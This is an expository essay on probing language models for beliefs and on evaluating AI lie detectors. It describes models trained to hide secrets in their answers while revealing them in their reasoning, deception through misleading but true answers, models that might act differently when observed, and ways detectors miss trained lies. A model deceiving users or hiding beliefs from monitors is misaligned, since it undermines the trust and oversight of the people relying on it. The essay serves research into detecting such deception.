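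### Whose opinions are consistent?

Levinstein and Herrmann have a more general objection, which is that being consistent doesn't single out truth. For any sentence x and any property P that the sentence might have,

Pr(x and P) + Pr(not-x or not-P) = 1

because the second statement is the negation of the first. Let P be "x is commonly believed". Then a set of probabilities can be perfectly coherent while tracking what is true and commonly believed.

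But this identity doesn't quite show that a probe could track that property and still have a low loss, because the probe has to score both x and not-x. Take "Scandium has the atomic number 21" and its negation. The first is true but not commonly believed, and the second is false. A probe that gave a high score only to sentences that are true and commonly believed would give both a 0, and the consistency loss would be 1, the highest possible. To make the scores add up to 1, the probe would need a different rule for the negated sentence, giving it a high score if it is true or if the original isn't commonly believed. Only a probe that could spot negations could switch rules, which some of the 2023 probes could do. No switch is needed if all the training sentences are about well-known facts.

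Suppose person X has a firm and consistent view on everything, and so accepts exactly one sentence in each pair. A probe could give 1 to every sentence X accepts and 0 to every sentence X rejects. It would use the same rule for both sentences in a pair, and its penalty would be zero no matter how often X is wrong.

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023), in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, proved a more general result. For any division of questions into two groups, however arbitrary, a probe has a penalty of zero if it gives "yes" a 1 and "no" a 0 for questions in one group and the reverse for questions in the other. The proof shows that such probes are possible but not that training will find them, so Farquhar and colleagues also ran experiments.

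In one experiment, they asked whether film reviews were positive or negative and added either "Banana" or "Shed" at random to the end of each prompt. With DeepMind's Chinchilla model, the probes classified the reviews no better than chance, and many of those trained by contrast-consistent search identified the added word perfectly. In another, they added a sentence saying whether a character called Alice thought the review was positive or negative. The probes then predicted Alice's opinion instead of the review's sentiment.

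Alice looks like a real case of person X, but Farquhar and colleagues point out that the probes may only have detected whether the word for her opinion matched the word at the end of the prompt. A third experiment is harder to explain this way because the final question didn't state her opinion. Instead, the prompt contained examples in which Alice gave wrong answers about companies because she disliked capitalism. On texts about companies, almost half of the probes trained by contrast-consistent search gave the answer Alice would have given. The others, which differed only in their random starting values, did not. Simpler methods were also mostly accurate here.

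Researchers could require a probe to satisfy more of the laws of probability. Levinstein and Herrmann expect this to rule out some properties without isolating truth. Farquhar and colleagues point out that the beliefs of the people a model simulates can be consistent too. Burns has suggested that there may be only a few such sets of beliefs, so researchers could pick out the model's own. Farquhar and colleagues doubt there are so few, because a model has to predict so many political groups, cultures and famous people. Even if there were only a few, researchers would need something other than consistency to choose between them, such as evidence about which set the model uses.

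### Testing lie detectors on known lies

Researchers have since built detectors specifically for lies and deception. To test one, they need examples in which they already know that the model believes the opposite of what it says. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025) argue in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* that such examples are lacking. For instance, a model trained to give wrong answers after a trigger word may have learned only to produce those answers, and have no view about whether they are true.

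Role play is another problem. In one scenario from *The MASK Benchmark* (2025), a test of honesty in language models, the model plays a secret service agent whom the President questions about a security breach. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro assured the President that everything was secure, but it described the agent's posture and steady voice, as if it were writing fiction. When Smith and colleagues told Gemini to stop role-playing, it almost always dropped the characters it had been given in this benchmark. But when they had told Gemini that it was Qwen, another company's model, they found it very hard to get it to say otherwise. They think this prompt may have changed what Gemini believed about itself, in which case it was mistaken rather than lying when it said it was Qwen.

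*The MASK Benchmark* defends attributing beliefs to models on the grounds that they answer related questions consistently, and that larger models are more consistent. This consistency is some evidence of what a model believes in ordinary conditions. But to call its answer in the role play a lie, one must also assume that the model still holds that belief when given the role-play prompt.

The UK AI Security Institute tried to build better test cases. In *Did you lie?*, Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026) trained 13 versions of two Qwen models to keep secrets. The models mentioned the secret in their chain of thought, the reasoning they write before answering, but denied it in the answer. One was trained to believe that the user was a woman. It used the feminine form of the verb when translating "Yesterday I went to the bakery" into French, but denied knowing the user's gender when asked directly.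 On new tasks where gender was relevant, such models acted on the secret belief 60% of the time with the older Qwen and 78% with the newer one.

Cooney and colleagues tested four detectors, and measured balanced accuracy, which is the average of the share of lies caught and the share of honest answers cleared. Guessing gives 0.5. They compared the trained secrets with lies that models told because of a prompt:

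| Detector | Lies due to a prompt (median) | Trained secrets (median) |
|---|---|---|
| Probe on the answer itself | 0.85 | 0.52 |
| Probe on the reply to "did you lie?" | 0.81 | 0.65 |
| Classifier using replies to 50 unrelated questions | 0.85 | 0.50 |

The fourth detector, another AI model that read the chain of thought, scored 0.82 on the trained secrets. But the researchers chose cases where the chain of thought revealed the belief, which gave this detector an advantage. They acknowledge that this is circular, since showing that a model secretly believes something is already a kind of lie detection.

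The score of 0.52 understates the first probe's performance. The probe rated a lie higher than an honest answer about three times out of four, but the cut-off for calling something a lie was in the wrong place for these models. The probe could be useful as one clue among several, but it is far too weak to support a confident claim about what a model believes. More encouragingly, in a comparison of 31 models, all four detectors tended to do better on the more capable ones, although this covered only lies due to a prompt.

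When Cooney and colleagues gave the models the gender secret in a prompt instead of training it in, the "did you lie?" probe scored 0.85, so the training probably made the lies harder to detect. The other two detectors in the table did badly even when the secret was in the prompt. They seem to have learned to recognise only certain kinds of lie, a known problem when properties coincide in the training data.

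A model can also deceive without saying anything false. In *Probing the Limits of the Lie Detector Approach to LLM Deception*, Berger (2026) gives the example of a model that is asked what hippos eat and answers that most African predators hunt medium-sized prey. He trained truth probes for three small models on Azaria and Mitchell's sentences, then tested them on 97 questions, each with an honest answer, a lie and a misleading answer that wasn't false. The probes flagged 79 to 84% of the lies but only 47 to 57% of the misleading answers. When he trained them on short dialogues instead, they flagged 64 to 83% of the misleading answers.

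Berger sees the gap as a blind spot in lie detectors. But a probe that tracked truth would not flag a true sentence, however misleading, and these probes flagged about half of the true but misleading answers, compared with 18 to 28% of the honest ones. They may have been responding partly to how odd a sentence sounded, which could help catch deception but isn't the same as reading a belief.

Berger suggests also probing for what the model thinks its listener believes, so that a detector could look for statements likely to mislead that listener. The detector would then have to distinguish the model's own beliefs from the listener's. In the experiments with Alice, however, probes trained to find what a model knows often found a character's opinion instead.

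## What an inner state must do to count as a belief

Herrmann and Levinstein propose four conditions for telling whether a probe has found a belief or just something that tends to go along with truth:

- Accuracy: what researchers read off the state is mostly right, on questions where the model ought to know the answer.
- Coherence: the readings roughly obey logic or the laws of probability, and stay the same when someone rewords a sentence.
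- Uniformity: the same method can read the state whatever the subject.
- Use: the model relies on the state, as one relies on a belief, to work out what to write.

Each condition is a matter of degree. The better a state meets them, the more helpful Herrmann and Levinstein think it is to treat the state as a belief. The conditions are partly practical, as is the decision to look inside the model. The state should do for the model roughly what beliefs do for people, but researchers should also be able to find and read it, so a state that nobody could interpret would not qualify even if it played that role.

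### Accuracy

One reason to attribute beliefs to a model is that true beliefs can explain why it performs well. If a model internally labeled statements as true or false, but the labels were mostly wrong and this made no difference to its performance, calling them beliefs wouldn't help explain that performance.

Researchers test accuracy by comparing a probe's outputs with the truth values of sentences they already know to be true or false. If the outputs are credences, they use a strictly proper scoring rule. Passing this test isn't enough for an inner state to count as a belief, because other properties coincide with truth on such sentences, and because of the problem with the uncle and his shares.

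The accuracy requirement also seems to exclude believers who are systematically wrong, such as medieval astronomers, who had beliefs about the sun even though they thought it went round the earth. Herrmann and Levinstein reply that the requirement applies only to suitable questions. Someone trying to understand a speaker of an unknown language starts with whether it is raining or whether there are chairs in the room, not with monetary policy. She assumes that the speaker is mostly right about such simple things, because otherwise she couldn't connect the speaker's words to the world. Philosophers call this assumption the principle of charity. Medieval astronomers meet the requirement because they were right about things like rain and chairs, even though they were wrong about the sun.

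Donald Davidson held that an interpreter must treat her subject as a "believer of truths". In David Lewis's more forgiving version, she should attribute to the subject the errors she would have made with the same evidence and training. This better suits a model trained on a false encyclopedia. Herrmann and Levinstein consider requiring reasonable beliefs instead of true ones, but they find reasonableness much harder to test, because it's difficult to say which falsehoods a model should believe after being trained on most of the good writing on the internet. They allow that reasonableness may be the better standard for models trained on specially made data.

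No one could be wrong about everything and still be coherent. Suppose a model accepted every false sentence and rejected every true one. It would accept "Paris is in France and Proust was German", which is false, but reject "Paris is in France", which is true. Accepting a combined statement while rejecting one of its parts is incoherent, so a coherence requirement would rule out this model even without an accuracy requirement.

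Researchers face a more awkward problem in working out which questions a model ought to get right. They can reason from its training data, but the most obvious evidence that a model knows the capitals of countries is that it answers questions about them correctly. The search for an inner state therefore depends on behaviour from the start.

### Coherence

Suppose a probe assigns "Paris is in France" a credence of 0.9 and "Proust was a French author" a credence of 0.8. The laws of probability then require its credence in "Paris is in France and Proust was a French author" to be between 0.7 and 0.8. It can't be higher because the combined statement can't be more likely than either part, and it can't be lower because the chance that at least one part is false is at most 0.1 + 0.2. A credence of 0.5 would violate these laws, even though each of the first two looked sensible.

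The condition has a second part, which Herrmann and Levinstein call richness. The method has to work on sentences built with "and", "or" and "not", not just on simple sentences. It should also give the same answer for "the cup is to the right of the dog" and "the dog is to the left of the cup", which describe the same scene.

Herrmann and Levinstein ask for coherence for three reasons. Theories of rational belief generally require it, a measurement should not depend on superficial wording, and a model whose readings contradicted each other would have no single view of the world to discover. They don't expect perfect coherence, because people aren't perfectly coherent either.

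Researchers can test coherence, unlike accuracy, on questions nobody can answer, such as whether the number of stars in the Milky Way is even or odd. But coherence alone is too weak a test of belief, because the views of a consistent character the model is simulating would also pass.

### Uniformity

Uniformity means that the same inner state marks truth across subjects, such as cities, numbers and the qualities of job applicants. Researchers could then train a probe on cities and numbers, where they know the answers, and use it to read a model's beliefs about job applicants, where they don't. To test for uniformity, they train a probe on one subject and try it on another. A probe that passes may still not be tracking truth, because an inner state that marks claims as widely believed could also be the same for every subject.

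The early evidence was mixed. Samuel Marks and Max Tegmark (2023) found that activations differ between true and false sentences in one direction for plain statements about cities and in another for negated ones. One of their explanations was that models represent truth separately for different kinds of statement, "without having a unified truth feature". They also found that a shared pattern becomes clearer in larger models.

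Later work by Bürger and colleagues, which Friedman and Duede describe, suggests how both findings could be right. It identified two directions, a general one for truth and another that depends on whether the sentence contains a negation. Suppose a true plain sentence moves the activation 1 unit along the general direction and 1.2 units along the other, while a true negated sentence moves it 1 unit along the general direction and 1.2 units backwards along the other. A probe that has seen only plain sentences will tend to rely on both movements. If it weights them by their size, it scores a true plain sentence at

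1 × 1 + 1.2 × 1.2 = 2.44

and a true negated sentence at

1 × 1 − 1.2 × 1.2 = −0.44,

so it calls the negated sentence false. A probe that used only the general direction would score both sentences at 1. This may be how a probe can do worse than chance on negations even when the model does have a common mark for truth.

Herrmann and Levinstein hold that what counts as uniform depends on the methods available. Marks and Tegmark found that probes for more complex sentences work better at later layers, perhaps because the model assesses the parts of a sentence before the whole. If researchers learned to predict which layer to read for each sentence, a state that moved between layers could still count as highly uniform.

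Uniformity is mostly a convenience for researchers rather than a feature of belief, and Herrmann and Levinstein openly call it a pragmatic requirement. If a brain turned out to store beliefs about faces and beliefs about arithmetic in quite different ways, nobody would conclude that its owner lacked either. Herrmann and Levinstein accept that a model that tracks truth in different ways for different subjects would have beliefs in some sense, though no single belief-like state. It does seem essential that beliefs on different subjects can be used together. A model planning a trip has to combine a fact about a city with a calculation about money, but it could do this without storing them in the same form.

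### Use and the umbrella

A state could meet the first three conditions and have no effect on anything the model writes. In Herrmann and Levinstein's imagined test for use, researchers would do the following:

1. They tell the model that it is raining, that the user doesn't want to get wet, and that the user could bring an umbrella, a newspaper or an apple. The model recommends the umbrella.
2. They find the activation for "umbrellas help keep people dry", which lies well towards the "true" end of the direction that the probe identified.
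3. They push this activation towards the "false" end and ask again.
4. The model now recommends the newspaper, because it gives at least some temporary protection.

The choice of the newspaper matters because a sensible person would suggest it if she thought umbrellas didn't work. If the model recommended the apple or wrote gibberish, the researchers might simply have damaged it.

The example is deliberately simplified. The prompt doesn't state that umbrellas keep people dry, so an ordinary model wouldn't compute an activation for that sentence while answering. Researchers would have to add the sentence to the prompt or find where the model uses what it has learned about umbrellas.

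An experiment by Meng and colleagues (2022), which Chalmers discusses in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, comes close to the second option. They found a middle layer that was important for completing "The Eiffel Tower is in" with "Paris", and altered it so that the model produced "Rome" instead. The edited model also produced advice to fly to Rome to see the tower, which looks like the effect of a changed belief. But it didn't complete "Rome has a tower called" with "the Eiffel Tower". The model passed part of the test for use but failed on coherence, because the edit didn't carry over to the reversed form of the statement.

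In a simpler test, Marks and Tegmark asked a model whether a statement was true or false, altered the activations that seemed to encode its truth, and measured the change in the probabilities of the words "True" and "False". This shows whether the state affects the model's verdict on a statement, while the umbrella test checks whether it affects advice about something else.

Either test needs a comparison, because pushing activations in any direction can change what a model writes. *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought* (2026) describes probes that predict a model's yes-or-no answer before it begins to reason. Pushing the activations along the probe's direction changed the answers more than an unrelated push did, but the unrelated push also had some effect. Very hard pushes also produced answers that the researchers' software couldn't interpret. In *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant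 Behaviours in Large Language Models* (2026), the text often became incoherent when the push was strong in either direction. So if a model gives worse advice after a strong push, that is only weak evidence that its beliefs changed.

Conversely, a direction can reflect truth in a model's activations at some layer without the model using it there. *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (2026) reports that pushing the activations at an early layer of a LLaMA model along a standard direction for truthfulness did not make its answers more truthful.

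### Testing for use without knowing the goal

Herrmann and Levinstein admit that use is hard to check because what a model does depends on more than its beliefs. True beliefs help both an honest adviser and a deceitful one, but the two behave differently. A model that secretly wants the user to get wet would recommend the apple before the push. After the push, it thinks umbrellas are useless and might recommend the umbrella, giving the user better advice because it has acquired a false belief.

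Researchers could partly address this by varying the goal as well as the belief. Suppose they tell the model that the user is an actor who needs to get soaked for a scene. The model should advise against the umbrella, and after the push it should have less reason to. If the push changed a belief, the model would become less likely to recommend the umbrella to someone who wants to stay dry and more likely to recommend it to the actor. If the push only made the model less inclined to write "umbrella", the recommendation would become less likely in both cases.

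This works if the model adopts the goals it is given. The experiments on stated probabilities and bets relied on the same assumption. It doesn't reveal hidden goals. To count as a belief, a state that passes the test for use must also guide behaviour in the way a belief does, because desires guide behaviour too.

### All four conditions at once

In *LLM Beliefs Are in Their Heads*, Mendozza and Søgaard (2026) applied all four conditions to language models that write one word at a time. They used linear probes on the main stream of activations that runs through the layers and on single attention heads, the units that move information between words.

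Large models did well on accuracy. Pushing activations along the probes' directions reliably changed what the models did, which Mendozza and Søgaard count as use. Probes trained on varied data found directions for truth that were consistent across subjects, which counts as uniformity. Coherence was only "moderate". The results for single heads were particularly encouraging, and Mendozza and Søgaard conclude that they support attributing beliefs to models on some standard accounts, such as minimal functionalism, which defines beliefs by a few things they do.

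They measured coherence with calibrated probes and by testing probes on datasets they weren't trained on. A probe is calibrated if, for example, 80% of the sentences it scores at 0.8 are true, so "moderate" doesn't mean that the models contradicted themselves half the time. Calibration also isn't quite the same as coherence, because a probe could be well calibrated overall and still give different scores to two wordings of the same statement. Testing on new datasets measures coherence when the probe moves from plain sentences to negations, but moving from cities to chemistry is closer to a test of uniformity.

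This is the most direct support so far for the idea that one inner state can do all four jobs, and it goes well beyond the failures of 2023. The finding on uniformity needs qualifying because probes trained on varied data will favour whatever the subjects have in common. The finding on use is stronger evidence of belief if the model's behaviour changed as in the umbrella example, to what would make sense if the altered statement were false.

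### Beliefs that last

All four conditions apply to a model at a single moment, but people's beliefs persist and change in a fairly orderly way. On the standard Bayesian view, someone who learns a fact should move to the credences she previously had conditional on that fact. Suppose she thinks it equally likely that a ball will come from an urn with 90% red balls or from one with 30%. When she sees that the ball is red, her credence in the first urn should rise to

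(0.5 × 0.9) / (0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.3) = 0.75.

Herrmann and Levinstein leave out requirements for coherence over time, for now. Philosophers agree less about them than about coherence at a single moment, and in 2024 researchers had no sophisticated way to track a model's beliefs over time with probes. Standard models also carried nothing over from one conversation to the next. Herrmann and Levinstein think it may be reasonable to expect some stability within a conversation. *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering* (2025) has since proposed a Bayesian account of how models change within a conversation, which treats both learning from the prompt and steering activations as ways of updating beliefs.

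The point about memory does not hold for an agent that keeps notes. Such an agent might write down that a supplier is unreliable, read the note a week later and order from someone else. The model computes new activations each time it runs, so none of them lasts the week. Chalmers distinguishes active judgments, which a network would encode in its activations, from standing beliefs, which it would encode in its weights, the numbers set by training. People have standing beliefs even when asleep, and the agent's note partly fills the role of such a belief.

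Leaving out stability therefore makes sense for a probe that reads a judgment as the model makes it, but less sense for a claim that an agent has believed something all week. To support that claim, researchers would have to show that the judgment returns whenever it is relevant, and that it changes when the agent gets new evidence but not when someone rephrases the task.

### Belief or working assumption?

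In *Interpretability Propositional and Mechanistic Needs Behavior*, Friedman and Duede argue that a state could meet all four conditions without being a belief. It could instead be what the philosopher Michael Bratman calls acceptance, which is treating something as true for the purpose of acting. A climber may believe that her rope will hold but plan as if it might break, because her life depends on it. What she accepts guides her actions, fits with her other assumptions and can concern any subject. Unlike acceptance, belief responds to evidence and stays the same when only the stakes change.

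This identifies a real gap, because uniformity requires a state to work across subjects, such as cities and numbers, but not across stakes. Pushing an acceptance towards falsity would also change a model's behaviour, so Mendozza and Søgaard's result on use doesn't show whether the state is a belief or an acceptance. Researchers could try reading the same probe while they raise the stakes and keep the evidence fixed, then while they change the evidence and keep the stakes fixed. Friedman and Duede think that current probes are too coarse for this and that designing suitable data would be a research project in itself.

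They also worry that researchers find the concepts they expect. Probes on the Othello model gave very different results depending on whether researchers classified squares as black or white, or as belonging to the current player or the opponent. A probe for "true" might likewise miss a distinction that the model makes but researchers don't.

Their remedy is to start by observing behaviour across many kinds of conversation, with different prompts, tools and amounts of earlier text. They borrow an example from neuroscience. Scientists studying electric fish had applied electrical signals to the whole fish. They then watched the fish hunt and learned that prey produce much narrower signals. When they applied those instead, they discovered a filtering mechanism they would otherwise have missed.

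The example is a good argument for using behaviour to decide what to look for, but a less persuasive one for relying mainly on behaviour, since the scientists still had to look inside the fish to find the mechanism. A fish also doesn't try to mislead the people watching it. Friedman and Duede acknowledge that a model might change its behaviour when it detects observation, which is when inner evidence would be most useful.

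### Solving for beliefs and desires together

The problem of inferring a belief without knowing the goal predates language models. In 1974, Lewis imagined someone who knows every physical fact about a man called Karl and has to work out what Karl believes, wants and means by his words. Philosophers call this problem radical interpretation. Davidson's version allows only evidence from behaviour. Chalmers describes a version for AI, in which the interpreter starts from the computational facts, such as a network's weights and activations, and relevant facts about its surroundings.

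The thought log that Chalmers wants would solve this problem continuously as a system runs. For a chess program, it might record the goal of winning, a credence of 0.8 that a certain queen move will win, and then the goal of making that move. This requires more than the four conditions do, because a truth probe needs someone to supply a sentence, whereas a log should include thoughts that nobody anticipated. Feng and colleagues (2024) took a step in this direction. They used separate probes for names and countries, and another to identify which go together, to recover statements such as "Greg lives in Italy" from a model's activations. Chalmers finds this promising but far from open-ended.

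A log also has to distinguish beliefs from goals. Chalmers points out that believing that lenders often deny loans to members of some group is different from wanting them to do so. A probe that detected only the idea of such denials would miss the difference.

Herrmann's newer paper covers desires and meanings as well as beliefs, whereas the four conditions were only for belief. According to its abstract on PhilPeople, it develops a framework for interpreting AI systems as agents, using the philosophical tradition of radical interpretation and the tools of mechanistic interpretability, the study of how a model's internal workings produce its behaviour. Working out a model's desires along with its beliefs addresses the difficulty with use, because the same change in belief leads to different advice from a model that wants to help and one that doesn't.

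But there may be more than one solution. *Can we propositionally interpret AI Agents?* (2026) uses Davidson's point that incompatible interpretations may fit equally well to object to thought logs. If he is right, the logs would depend partly on the interpreter's choices. Suppose a model recommends the newspaper. It may think that umbrellas don't work and want the user to stay dry, or it may know that they work and want the user to get damp. Changing the goal in the prompt or altering the activations could rule out one of these explanations, and inner evidence is valuable partly because it allows such tests. The objection is that some pairs of explanations might fit the results of every test.

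Herrmann and Levinstein can tolerate some indeterminacy about what a model believes, since they ask how useful it is to treat a state as a belief. This indeterminacy is a bigger problem for lie detection. One explanation of a model's bad advice is that it made a mistake, and another is that it deceived the user. If nothing about the model determines which explanation is correct, there is no fact about whether it lied.
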